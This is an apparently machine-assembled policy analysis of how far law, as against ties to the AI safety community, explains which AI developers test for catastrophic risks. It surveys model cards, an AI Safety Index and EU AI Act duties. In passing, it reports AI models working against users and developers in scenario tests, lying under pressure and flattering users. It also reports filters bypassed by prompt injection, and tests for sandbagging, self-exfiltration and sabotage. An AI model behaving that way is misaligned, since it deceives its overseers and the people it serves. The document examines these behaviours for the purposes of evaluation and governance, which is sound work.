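# How far law, rather than ties to the AI safety community, explains which AI developers test for catastrophic risks

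## What has to be separated, and why it is hard

Frontier risk testing means testing an advanced AI model for capabilities or tendencies that could contribute to catastrophic harm. The harms are chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattack, loss of human control, runaway automation of AI research, and large-scale manipulation. Some AI developers run such tests before each major release and publish long accounts of the results, while others publish nothing. Law may explain the difference, since the European Union, China and some American states now regulate advanced AI. A developer's ties to the AI safety community, the loose network of people and organisations that work on catastrophic risk from AI, may also explain it.

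Neither explanation is enough by itself, as a ranking from July 2026 shows. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts convened by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, graded nine developers on 37 indicators. Mistral, a French company whose home market has the most developed AI law, came last, with a score of 0.33 on a scale that runs to 4.3. Meta came fourth with 1.32, although it had refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for AI models, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. If strict law at home produced safe conduct, Mistral should have scored higher than Meta. Ties to the safety community do not explain much of the difference either, because both companies have few.

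The overall score is a rough guide to testing because it also covers governance, whistleblowing and public messaging. One indicator records whether the company answered the Institute's own survey, and Mistral did not answer it. The Institute is itself part of the safety community, so its scores may favour developers who share its concerns. Mistral replied that the framework does not suit its way of developing models, according to *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story published by NDTV. But the puzzle remains on the six risk-assessment indicators alone, where Meta received a D+ and Mistral an F.

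### What counts as frontier risk testing

For example, OpenAI tested its model GPT-5.5 on TroubleshootingBench, which has three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols written by experts. The questions are meant to be hard even for specialists. Twelve scientists with doctorates supplied the human baseline, and the 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4%. Written instructions alone seldom get a novice through difficult laboratory work, because someone has to see why a step failed. A model that can do this supplies part of the help an experienced colleague would give. OpenAI combined this test with several others, on subjects including virology and the design of proteins and DNA, and concluded that GPT-5.5 had "High" but not "Critical" biological capability on the company's own scale.

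These tests are meant to measure what a model can do, even if it would normally refuse. Anthropic and Meta therefore also test "helpful-only" variants, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, according to the Future of Life Institute. If the ordinary model refuses, testers learn little about what a user could get from it by bypassing the refusal. Developers also give the model tools and extra time to reason, because a weak result may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Even so, the link between test results and real-world harm is uncertain. Google DeepMind treats it as an open question and has therefore drawn on laboratory trials with human participants.

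Much of what is called safety testing is not frontier risk testing. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* reports a French-language benchmark result in which a 2024 Mistral model with an output filter was rated "Very Good" for its responses to prompts about hate, defamation, child sexual exploitation, weapons and other hazards. But the benchmark rates the filtered system's answers, which can be safe even if the model contains a great deal of knowledge about weapons. Tests for politically forbidden output, which matter in China, also assess what the system will say. A developer can therefore do a lot of safety testing, some of it required by law, without doing any frontier risk testing.

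In cybersecurity, developers can use the same benchmark to assess a model's risks or to advertise the model. Anthropic uses Cybench, a set of challenges from security competitions, in its assessment of cyber risk. Mistral also reports a Cybench score, 93%, for its newer flagship Large 4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. But Mistral markets Large 4, whose weights it released in October 2026, to coders and people who defend computer systems, so a high score is a selling point. The Future of Life Institute met the same problem with Z.ai, a Chinese developer that published a score on another cyber benchmark, and did not count the score as risk assessment. This seems right, because a capability score is evidence of frontier risk testing only when the developer asks what the score implies for harm.

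Outsiders see only the testing that a developer publicly discloses. The Institute concedes that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice and that it cannot verify companies' claims. An F for Mistral therefore means that Mistral has disclosed no tests, though it may have run some.

### Why developers with weak ties serve as a comparison group

Developers close to the safety community test a lot, but that doesn't show the community's influence, because they might have tested anyway. A company about to sell a model that can find software vulnerabilities has ordinary commercial reasons to learn what the model can do. Nobody can observe the same company without its ties, so the nearest substitute is a developer that has few. Six of the nine fit that description reasonably well: Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. If these weak-tie developers test little, the community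 looks influential. If they test about as much as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it looks as though testing would have come about without the community.

When developers with weak ties to the AI safety community test because the law requires it, an observer who thinks they test voluntarily will wrongly conclude that ties are unnecessary, when the law has substituted for them. Ignoring the law can also lead an observer to overestimate the effect of ties. Several rules fall most heavily on the largest developers with the most capable models, and developers with close ties are prominent among them, so some of the testing attributed to their ties may be legal compliance.

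So the comparison needs a measure of how much law applies to each developer, and the location of its head office is a poor one.

### Four questions about legal exposure

Legal exposure is the extent to which a binding rule requires a given developer to test a given model, together with what breaking the rule would cost. Four questions settle it:

1. Does the rule reach this developer?
2. Does it reach this model?
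3. Does it name this risk?
4. Would a breach cost anything?

Much of the law is irrelevant to the question about the developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. Outside the EU, it found no binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. In the United States, California's SB 53 reserves its fullest duties for large frontier developers, those that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn more than 500 million dollars a year. Mistral falls below the computing threshold on the estimates that Schwab and colleagues used, which date from July 2026, before Large 4.

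A law can also apply to a developer but not to the model being graded. The EU's AI Act requires systemic-risk evaluation only for the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Mistral lists Large 3, the model on which the panel graded it, as a "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk. If that classification is correct, Mistral comes from the most regulated market but had no duty under EU law to run frontier risk tests on Large 3, which would explain much of the puzzle.

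In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the EU code's safety chapter as relevant only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. But its *General FAQ* says providers without such models may sign the chapter too, so Mistral's signature does not show that it has such a model. A company that refuses to sign, like Meta, is still subject to the Act and has to show compliance by other means.

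The question of which risks the law covers matters most for China. Binding national rules there require security assessments before deployment and govern what a model must refuse. But the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule, and no national standard in force, that explicitly addresses frontier AI risks. A developer there can face strict laws and still have no legal reason to check whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon.

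The penalty for breaking a duty determines whether a company will plan for it or can ignore it. In China, penalties can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, and the authorities can suspend a service. Recommended technical standards carry no penalty of their own, though regulators consult them when judging compliance with the binding rules. In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are in binding law, and almost no evaluation body has the power to act on its findings.

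Each answer applies to a specific combination of developer, model, risk and date. Meta in 2024 and Meta in 2026 are different cases, as are the risks of biological weapons and cyberattacks from the same Chinese model.

### How law can change testing

Law affects testing most simply when a rule requires a test and the developer runs it. It can also affect testing in at least three other ways, each of which leaves different evidence, so the four questions alone are not enough to determine the law's effect.

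Anticipation occurs when a developer changes its conduct before a rule binds because it expects the rule. The Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese companies may align early with draft regulations to keep regulators' goodwill. One such draft, a recommended standard from Shanghai, lists deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons among the high-risk capabilities of large models, but its testing requirements are narrower and concern cyberattack. American developers also have much to anticipate. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills before Congress, all of which would create federal evaluations of advanced models. They also report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These plans may partly explain testing that begins this winter, even if no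 bill passes. Comparing conduct just before and just after a rule takes effect will miss anticipation, because the change has already happened.

Spillover is a rule's effect on conduct outside the territory or group of firms that it binds. Schwab and colleagues report both sides of a dispute over whether EU law has this effect on AI. One view is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, giving European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum. The other is that the safety measures in the EU code apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost too much and the code becomes the worldwide baseline for firms that sign it. For testing, the second view looks stronger to begin with, because a developer that has tested a model for Europe has tested it for every other market where it sells that model. Disclosure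 is easier to vary by market. Neither argument has much bearing on a wider kind of spillover, in which firms that no rule binds copy the practice of firms that are bound by one.

A duty to publish can make existing testing look new. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to summarise, when they release a new frontier model, their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A company that had tested privately for two years would seem to have started when it published its first report, though the law may have changed only what the public knows. Publication is still useful, and may lead a company to take more care over its tests, but that is different from causing the company to test.

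### The comparison wanted

The quantity of interest is the difference between the testing that a developer does and the testing that it would do with the same ties and no such law. Write T(ties, law) for the amount of frontier risk testing under given conditions. Then, for one developer and one model,

effect of law = T(actual ties, actual law) − T(actual ties, no such law).

Only the first term is observable, and only as far as the developer discloses its tests. In the second term, "no such law" has to mean that nobody expected the law either. Otherwise the baseline includes testing done in anticipation of the law, and the effect comes out too small. For the same reason, the law has to be absent from every market the developer serves, or the baseline will include spillover from those markets.

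The same published record can fit very different effects of law, depending on what each developer would test without it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer with close ties to the AI safety community tests in all five of the risk areas named at the outset and a developer with weak ties tests in two, a visible gap of three. If the developer with weak ties tests in those two areas only because a law requires it, and the other would test in all five regardless, the gap without law would be five, so the visible gap understates the difference left for ties to explain. If instead law accounts for three of the five areas at the developer with close ties and neither of the two at the other, both would test in two areas without law, and ties would have no difference left to explain.

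Three further differences between developers travel with both law and ties:

- Capability matters because a weaker model gives its developer less to worry about, and Large 4, on the general index that Tom's Hardware cites, trails at least five Chinese open models.
- Size matters because expert baselines and outside evaluators cost money, and also because a revenue threshold can decide whether a rule applies.
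- Open release of weights matters because anyone who downloads a model can modify it and strip out its safeguards, which makes prior testing more important but leaves the developer fewer ways to act on a bad result.

Nine developers are too few to separate these factors statistically. The three with close ties to the AI safety community all keep their leading models closed and are all subject to American law, so the sample has no developer with close ties and an open flagship model, and none with close ties and a Chinese home market. Nine cases can still refute a sweeping claim. Mistral, for example, shows that a head office in the EU does not guarantee disclosed frontier risk testing. But nine cases cannot establish what share of testing law explains. At most, they support a judgement, for each developer, about whether law is a likely, possible or unlikely cause.

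## Recording what each developer tests

Comparing developers requires a record of their testing that someone else could check. This record can cover only disclosed testing, which a developer has described in public.

The record needs one flagship model per developer, because a developer may test its best model thoroughly and its cheaper ones hardly at all. It also needs a fixed list of risk areas. For each area, the observer notes whether the developer reports a test, how the testers drew out the model's full ability, whether outsiders tested the model before release, and whether the developer tied the result to a decision, such as adding a safeguard, delaying the release or going ahead. The tie to a decision matters because, without it, even a frightening result might not change what the developer does.

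The grading sheets behind the July 2026 index already contain most of this information. The Future of Life Institute compiled them from public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table below summarizes them. "Rated" means the developer reported a test and compared the result with a threshold or a level of risk. "Tested" means it reported a test without making that comparison. A dash means the Institute found no disclosed test.

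| Developer and model | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Rated | Tested | Rated | Rated | Tested |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Rated | Rated | Rated | Tested | – |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Rated | Rated | Rated | Rated | Rated |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Rated | Rated | Rated | Rated | – |
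| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Tested | Tested | – | Tested | Tested |
| DeepSeek, V4 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | – | – | – | – | – |
| Mistral, Large 3 | – | – | – | – | – |

One cell, manipulation at xAI, is based on the developer's own document. The Institute included manipulation in its xAI entry on deception and sycophancy, but xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) also reports a persuasion test called MakeMeSay. Grok 4.1 had a win rate of zero on this test, in which one model tries to get another to say a codeword without using the word itself.

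xAI, OpenAI and Meta each have four filled cells, but the tests behind those cells differ enormously, so the count is a poor measure.

### What the five developers tested

In biology, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all used the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-level questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Anthropic also had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts test whether Claude Opus 4.7 could help with known weapons. They found it good at pulling together published work, weak on novel approaches, and overconfident that difficult steps would succeed. Anthropic concluded that the model needed at least ASL-3 protections, a tier of safeguards in its own policy, but did not cross the threshold for novel weapons. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro gives accurate and usable information, but that its instructions for the critical stages are too incomplete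 to be much help to an attacker with limited resources.

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of a 35-challenge subset of Cybench, a set of problems from security competitions. Anthropic says it needs new measures because recent models score close to the maximum on tests of this kind. It gave the model no formal cyber rating because its policy has no cyber threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" but not "Critical" because it judged that the model could not independently produce a complete working attack on well-defended real targets. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google DeepMind's early-warning alert threshold for cyberattack but not the critical level above it.

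For automated AI research, OpenAI used 20 problems that had delayed its own researchers and engineers. Google DeepMind used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that each take a person several hours, leaving out the two that need internet access. Anthropic's conclusion relied less on tests than the table might suggest. The company looked at whether its models' capabilities had started to improve twice as fast, and a senior officer judged from daily use whether Opus 4.7 could replace experienced researchers. Anthropic also ran task-based tests but did not use them to reach its conclusion, so a record of the tests alone would omit the basis for it.

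The tests for loss of control are the hardest to compare. Google DeepMind ran four challenges on stealth and 11 on situational awareness, which is a model's grasp of its own circumstances, including whether someone is testing it. OpenAI found GPT-5.5 "slightly more misaligned" than earlier models but saw no evidence of severe misbehaviour. xAI measured how often Grok 4.1 lies under pressure and how readily it agrees with a user's mistaken suggestions, which are reasonable measures but fall far short of testing whether a model could evade its developer's control.

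Even leading developers leave gaps in testing for manipulation. In a Google DeepMind study with human participants, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed people's beliefs more effectively than a non-AI baseline did. Anthropic tested two scenarios, on voter suppression and political polarisation. OpenAI disclosed no manipulation tests for GPT-5.5, probably because its safety policy didn't cover persuasion. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the risks the policy did cover as biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. So an empty cell can simply reflect a developer's choice of which risks to track.

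By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind. They include all five developers with filled rows in the table, but not Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. The testing could easily have come before the policies, since a company that already tests has practices to describe, so this overlap doesn't show that writing a policy leads a company to test.

No developer reported a human uplift trial for any of the nine models. These trials compare how well people do a dangerous task, or a safe stand-in for one, with and without the model's help. Anthropic ran such trials for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and Panoplia Laboratories ran one that included Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

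### How hard the testers tried

Much depends on how many attempts the testers give the model. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds on 10% of single attempts would succeed at least once in 30 attempts about 96% of the time, and the second figure is the one that matters to an attacker who can keep trying.

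Some of the gap between Anthropic's 96% on Cybench and xAI's 39% for Grok 4.1 could come from how the companies ran the test. Anthropic ran ten trials per challenge and reported the success rate on single attempts, while xAI does not state the number of attempts. Meta reported Cybench results for between one and 30 attempts and allowed up to 100 submitted answers per challenge. It also gave the model a Linux computer and let it install more software. OpenAI scored its own competition-style problems on 12 attempts.

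xAI did remove its safeguards before testing for dangerous capabilities, which is an important step. But it describes little else that would help to bring out the model's full ability. In METR's comparison, seven of the twelve policies included a commitment to do this properly, and xAI's was not among them.

### Who else tested the models

Anthropic named one outside tester for Claude Opus 4.7, the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI named five for GPT-5.5: the UK institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and the specialist groups Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. Google DeepMind named Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Meta named eight organisations, more than any developer with close ties to the safety community.

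The number of outside testers a developer names is a weak guide to the quality of the testing. Two of Meta's eight testers, Scale AI and Handshake AI, tested whether the model refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to get round its refusals, rather than what it can do. Anthropic's single tester could read the model's full written reasoning when looking for misaligned behaviour. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that its outside testers finished before staff across the company began using the model, whereas OpenAI's finished after broad internal use had begun. None of the nine developers disclosed an independent check of its internal evaluations.

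Contracts for outside testing could also be counted twice, because a developer's partnerships can count as ties to the safety community. When Meta hires Apollo Research, which works on catastrophic AI risk, an observer could record the contract both as testing and as a tie. Ties and testing would then rise together even if ties had no effect on testing. It is cleaner to record such contracts only as testing and to measure ties by founders, staff and funders, or by partnerships that began before the testing did.

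### Meta's long report and xAI's short card

Meta and xAI are both American developers with weak ties to the safety community, so comparing their documents is useful. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* has more than 50 pages on three risk domains: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control, which for Meta includes automated AI research. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 is six pages long, including references.

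Meta's biological tests show how a company can tie test results to a decision. Its testers examined Muse Spark, a helpful-only version of it, and the Meta AI product that people use. They ran the most sensitive tests on an isolated computer cluster without external tools, so Meta treats those results as a lower bound. The scores were high enough that Meta could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to one of its threat scenarios, and it rated the model "high risk" before safeguards. After adding safeguards, Meta judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released the model. Readers may doubt the final judgement, but they can see what Meta measured and at what point it used the results in its decision.

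Meta rated Muse Spark "moderate" for cybersecurity after tests that included competition problems, complex real-world tasks and social engineering. For loss of control, it looked at whether Muse Spark might sabotage AI research or copy itself out of Meta's systems. It also considered whether a model could perform selectively in tests, which would make the other results unreliable. It judged Muse Spark's research ability too limited for long, creative work that might exceed Meta's capacity to evaluate it.

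Muse Spark was also tested on PropensityBench, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. This benchmark gives a model simulated tools and 5,874 scenarios in which pressures such as limited resources make a harmful shortcut attractive. It measures how often the model takes the shortcut, whether or not it could actually carry out the harm. Muse Spark took it less often than other leading models. This is evidence about what the model tends to do, and would not offset a high score for dangerous capability if someone tried to misuse the model.

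xAI sorts its tests into three groups, which xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) calls abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities. Only the last group measures what Grok could help someone do. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Grok 4.1 scored 61% against 22% for human experts. It scored 37% against 38% on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and 34% against 77% on reading scientific figures.

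xAI draws little from these numbers. It reports that Grok 4.1 does about as well as Grok 4 and other leading models, and that it has added filters to block requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge. So there is some link between result and action, which the Institute's sheets underplay. The filter for biology missed 3% of test requests, and 20% when the testers used prompt injection, a way of disguising or adding instructions to get past a safeguard. But xAI assigns no level of risk. Comparison with rival models is also a poor substitute for a threshold, because every leading model could become more dangerous at once without any of them standing out.

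Grok 4.1 was dishonest on 49% of questions in MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, up from 43% for Grok 4. Its sycophancy rate rose from 7% to 19%. Here too, xAI does not say in the card how large a rise would have led it to change its release plans.

### What an empty cell can hide

The Institute's usual entry for the four developers with empty rows is "Not Mentioned", which does not establish that they did not test. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety testing, although it had signed international commitments in Seoul that included transparency about its risk assessments. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August, with evaluations of dangerous capabilities. A record made in July would have had an empty row for Grok 4, but xAI may well have already run the tests. When it released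 Grok 4.1, it described its pre-deployment testing as largely similar to what the Grok 4 card had set out.

Z.ai is a more puzzling case. The Institute notes that the company released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final round of safety evaluations, but found no details of those evaluations. Some evaluation therefore seems to have taken place, but it may have covered only harmful answers, which Chinese law gives Z.ai reason to check. Z.ai said in the survey that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, and that answer should have a different code from silence. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not answer the survey, so an observer can infer less about them.

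Evidence about an earlier model can help, but it belongs in a separate row. DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature* includes a safety evaluation, but it predates V4 and so cannot fill V4's cells. A press report that a company privately tests for frontier risks deserves a note, but it should count as disclosed testing only if it identifies the model, the risk and the method, so that rumours are not treated like published results.

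Filled cells can also leave out important information. OpenAI told the Institute that some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private, and that OpenAI has the final say over what its own system cards contain. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results, and argues for auditors with access to confidential material. Until such audits are common, disclosures can understate how much a developer tests and make the results look more reassuring than they were.

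A law that changed only what a developer publishes would therefore change the record, and results given to a regulator in confidence would not appear in it.

### Capability scores that look like risk tests

*GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's technical report, includes the model's result on CyberGym, a benchmark of whether AI systems can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The Future of Life Institute gives the score as 43.2%. Anthropic used the same benchmark, with 1,507 tasks, in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.7. The Institute counted Anthropic's result as risk assessment, but not Z.ai's.

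Both companies learned much the same kind of fact about their models, but only Anthropic used its score in a judgement about cyber risk.

A drawback of counting a score only when its developer considers the harm is that a developer could fill a cell in the record by adding one sentence about risk below a benchmark table. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) comes close to this in its section on cybersecurity. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of the Cybench tasks, and xAI reasons that because this does not exceed the best current models, it does not substantially increase the risk. This argument is thin, but it is about harm, so "tested" is the right entry. Keeping "rated" separate from "tested" reduces this problem. Listing published capability scores such as GLM-5's beside the record also helps, because a reader who disagrees with the rule can then apply a different one.

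### Newer models change the record

The Future of Life Institute graded xAI on Grok 4.1, from November 2025, although xAI had published its card for Grok 4.20 on 7 April 2026, almost two months before the cut-off for evidence. For DeepSeek, by contrast, the Institute used V4, which came out after it had chosen its companies using an April leaderboard. The use of the older Grok model matters because xAI reports outside testing of Grok 4.20, whereas the Institute found no outside testers specified for Grok 4.1. xAI says outside evaluators tested the refusals of an early version of Grok 4.20, with a focus on catastrophic risk, and looked for deceptive and scheming behaviour, but it does not name them or give their results.

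The Grok 4.20 card also has a better test for loss of control. xAI used an automated tool to place the model in detailed scenarios and recorded how often it worked against the people it was serving. Grok 4.20 worked against users in 14% of the relevant scenarios, down from 22% for Grok 4.1, and against xAI in 4%, down from 12%. But it did worse than Grok 4.1 when the system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to the model) encouraged misuse, going along in 32% of cases, up from 20%.

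More testing did not always bring more careful interpretation. In its cards for both Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, xAI says that the model does worse than humans on a set of questions about genetic cloning, a biological capability the company treats as relevant to weapons. This was true of Grok 4.1, which scored 46% against a human baseline of 60%. But the table in the newer card shows that Grok 4.20 scored 67%, above the baseline.

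xAI's model cards have since grown. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section called "R&D Enablement" with two evaluations, in the area where Grok 4.1's row is empty. The section's title alone does not make them risk tests. xAI would also have to consider what the results imply for runaway automation, the same kind of requirement that applies to GLM-5's CyberGym score. xAI's document for Grok 4.6 is more than 30 pages long and lists at least five evaluations on biology and chemistry and four on cyber, including CyberGym, up from two on cyber in Grok 4.1's card. The comparison of conduct before and after each legal date addresses whether any law prompted this growth.

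Meta's later documents mostly extend what it did for Muse Spark. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the same three domains and describes how Meta decided to deploy the model. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* compares Meta's models with rivals on refusals. The Contemplating version scored 95.4 on one biological refusal test, against 98.0 for Muse Spark and 61.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores measure refusals, so they should not be entered in a capability cell. Meta gave its rating of "moderate or lower" for the model's use as a chat interface inside Meta AI, so the rating would not apply to a version whose weights anyone could download.

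The empty rows for Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai cover only the named models as of 3 June 2026. A newer model from any of these developers would need a new row, and a benchmark score the developer advertised would not be enough by itself to fill a cell.

Even the fuller rows mix information from different dates. Much of the detail for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from Google DeepMind's report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, because the newer model's card refers readers to that report. This is reasonable if the models are similar, but an observer should mark such entries as inherited from the earlier model. Reported scores can also change when the model hasn't. xAI gives Grok 4's score on the Virology Capabilities Test as 60% in the Grok 4.1 card and 55% in the Grok 4.20 card. The earlier card's figure covers only questions without images, which may explain the difference.

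### Whose yardstick

The Institute belongs to the AI safety community, whose influence the record is meant to help measure, and its list of risk areas resembles those in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One panellist objected that this definition of dangerous capabilities was too narrow and left out harms, including deaths, that AI products may already have caused.

The record depends partly on which risk areas are listed. METR found that the most common threat models in company policies were biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. If the list covered only these three areas, the gaps at OpenAI and Meta would disappear and xAI would fall behind. If it covered only biology and cyberattack, all five developers would have full rows, and xAI would differ from the others only in the quality of its tests. The other four developers' rows would stay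 empty under either list. Adding tests for politically forbidden or otherwise unlawful output would probably fill some of the Chinese developers' cells, but the result would no longer be a record of frontier risk testing.

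## Working out exposure to European Union law

Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai disclosed no frontier risk tests for the models in the record, but EU law may have required some of them to test. Whether it did depends largely on how much computing power each developer used for training, which outsiders usually have to estimate.

The relevant law is the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces them.

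### Which developers and models the Act reaches

The duties fall on the "provider" of a model. The European Commission's FAQ on these duties defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The company can be based anywhere. A model is placed on the market when it first becomes available in the EU, whether through a download, a cloud service, an app or an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use the model). So a Chinese developer that posts its weights for anyone to download is a provider, just as Mistral is.

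A company that adapts someone else's model rarely becomes a provider itself. Under the Commission's interpretation, it does so only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and most adaptations use far less. So if a Chinese developer ignores the Act and skips the required tests, a European firm that builds on its open model will rarely have to run them.

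Keeping a model in-house doesn't always avoid the Act either, because the Commission also treats a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service it sells. All this is the Commission's interpretation. The Commission will base enforcement on it, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A model's exposure also depends on its release date. Under *Article 111*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces online, providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 comply. All nine models in the record came out after the 2025 date, so none gets the extra time. If Grok 4, which is not among the nine, reached European users when xAI released it in July 2025, it does get the extra time, and EU law did not yet require the tests that xAI described that August.

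It is less clear which deadline applies to updates of older models. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, sets out two easy cases. The later deadline applies if both the original and the modified version came out before August 2025, and it doesn't apply if both came out afterwards. A new modification of an old model fits neither case, so an observer should be careful about calling it exempt.

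### What the Act requires of testing

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53*, an annotated copy of the provision, lists in full. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how it tested the model and what it found;
- give information to companies that build the model into their own products;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
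- publish a summary of the training content.

None of these duties requires a provider to test for catastrophic risk. A provider that never checked whether its model could help with a biological weapon can meet the documentation duty by recording the tests it did run.

The duty to test is in Article 55 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*) and covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against cyberattack.

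Article 53 exempts open-source developers from only the first two duties on the list, and only if they use a free and open licence and publish the model's weights, architecture and information on use. The Commission's FAQ adds that they must not charge for the model. The exemption never applies to a model with systemic risk, so developers of open models above the threshold have the same duty to test as developers of closed ones. Below the threshold, open-source developers may not even need documentation that the AI Office could ask to see.

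The Act defines systemic risk broadly, as risk that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale, including harm to public health, safety, public security or fundamental rights. Biological weapons would clearly count, but Article 55 doesn't mention them. Providers have to look in the Code of Practice for a list of specific dangers.

### How the Code makes the duty specific

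The Code's Safety and Security chapter specifies four systemic risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

These match four of the five risk areas in the record. The chapter treats the fifth, automated AI research, as a capability that can contribute to systemic risk, not as a specified risk of its own. Biological weapons and cyberattack are the only two areas that all five testing developers have in common, and a signatory that tested only for those two would fall short of the Code.

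Measure 3.2 of the chapter commits signatories to evaluations that are at least state of the art and suit both the model and the risk. They can use question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming, simulations or human uplift studies. The measure also requires some open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody predicted, because a fixed benchmark covers only what its designers chose to look for.

Appendix 3 requires evaluations to be scientifically rigorous and reproducible. Testers must draw out the model's full ability, for example by giving it tools, more time to reason, or further training on the task. Their effort should match what a realistic attacker could manage. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. xAI signed this chapter, but its public card for Grok 4.1 doesn't give the number of attempts per problem, so readers can't tell from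 the card alone whether xAI met the standard.

The chapter also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A signatory can do without them if its model is at least as safe as an existing model that has gone through the full process, or if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute found no named outside testers for Grok 4.1, which could mean that xAI relied on an exception, used testers it didn't disclose, or broke its commitment.

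Much of the resulting evidence stays private. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, but must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Article 55 also protects the confidentiality of information that authorities obtain under it, including trade secrets. OpenAI signed the full Code but disclosed no manipulation tests for GPT-5.5. It may have left out a risk the Code specifies, or it may have given the AI Office results it did not publish.

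### Who signed, and what a signature shows

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the list, and neither is any Chinese developer, including the three in the record.

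Meta publicly refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the Act required. The second claim has some basis, because the Act's article on systemic risk doesn't list specific risks or mention outside evaluators, and the Code does both. But a detailed code can also reduce uncertainty, since developers would otherwise have to guess what the AI Office will accept as "state of the art".

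Signatures on the Code of Practice are a poor measure of how much EU law applies to each developer, although they are public and easy to record. They measure willingness, whereas the legal duty comes from the Act. The Act binds Meta as much as it would if Meta had signed, and several signatories are small companies with no model near the threshold. According to the European Commission, a signatory can also withdraw at any time. Withdrawing would not change its legal duties.

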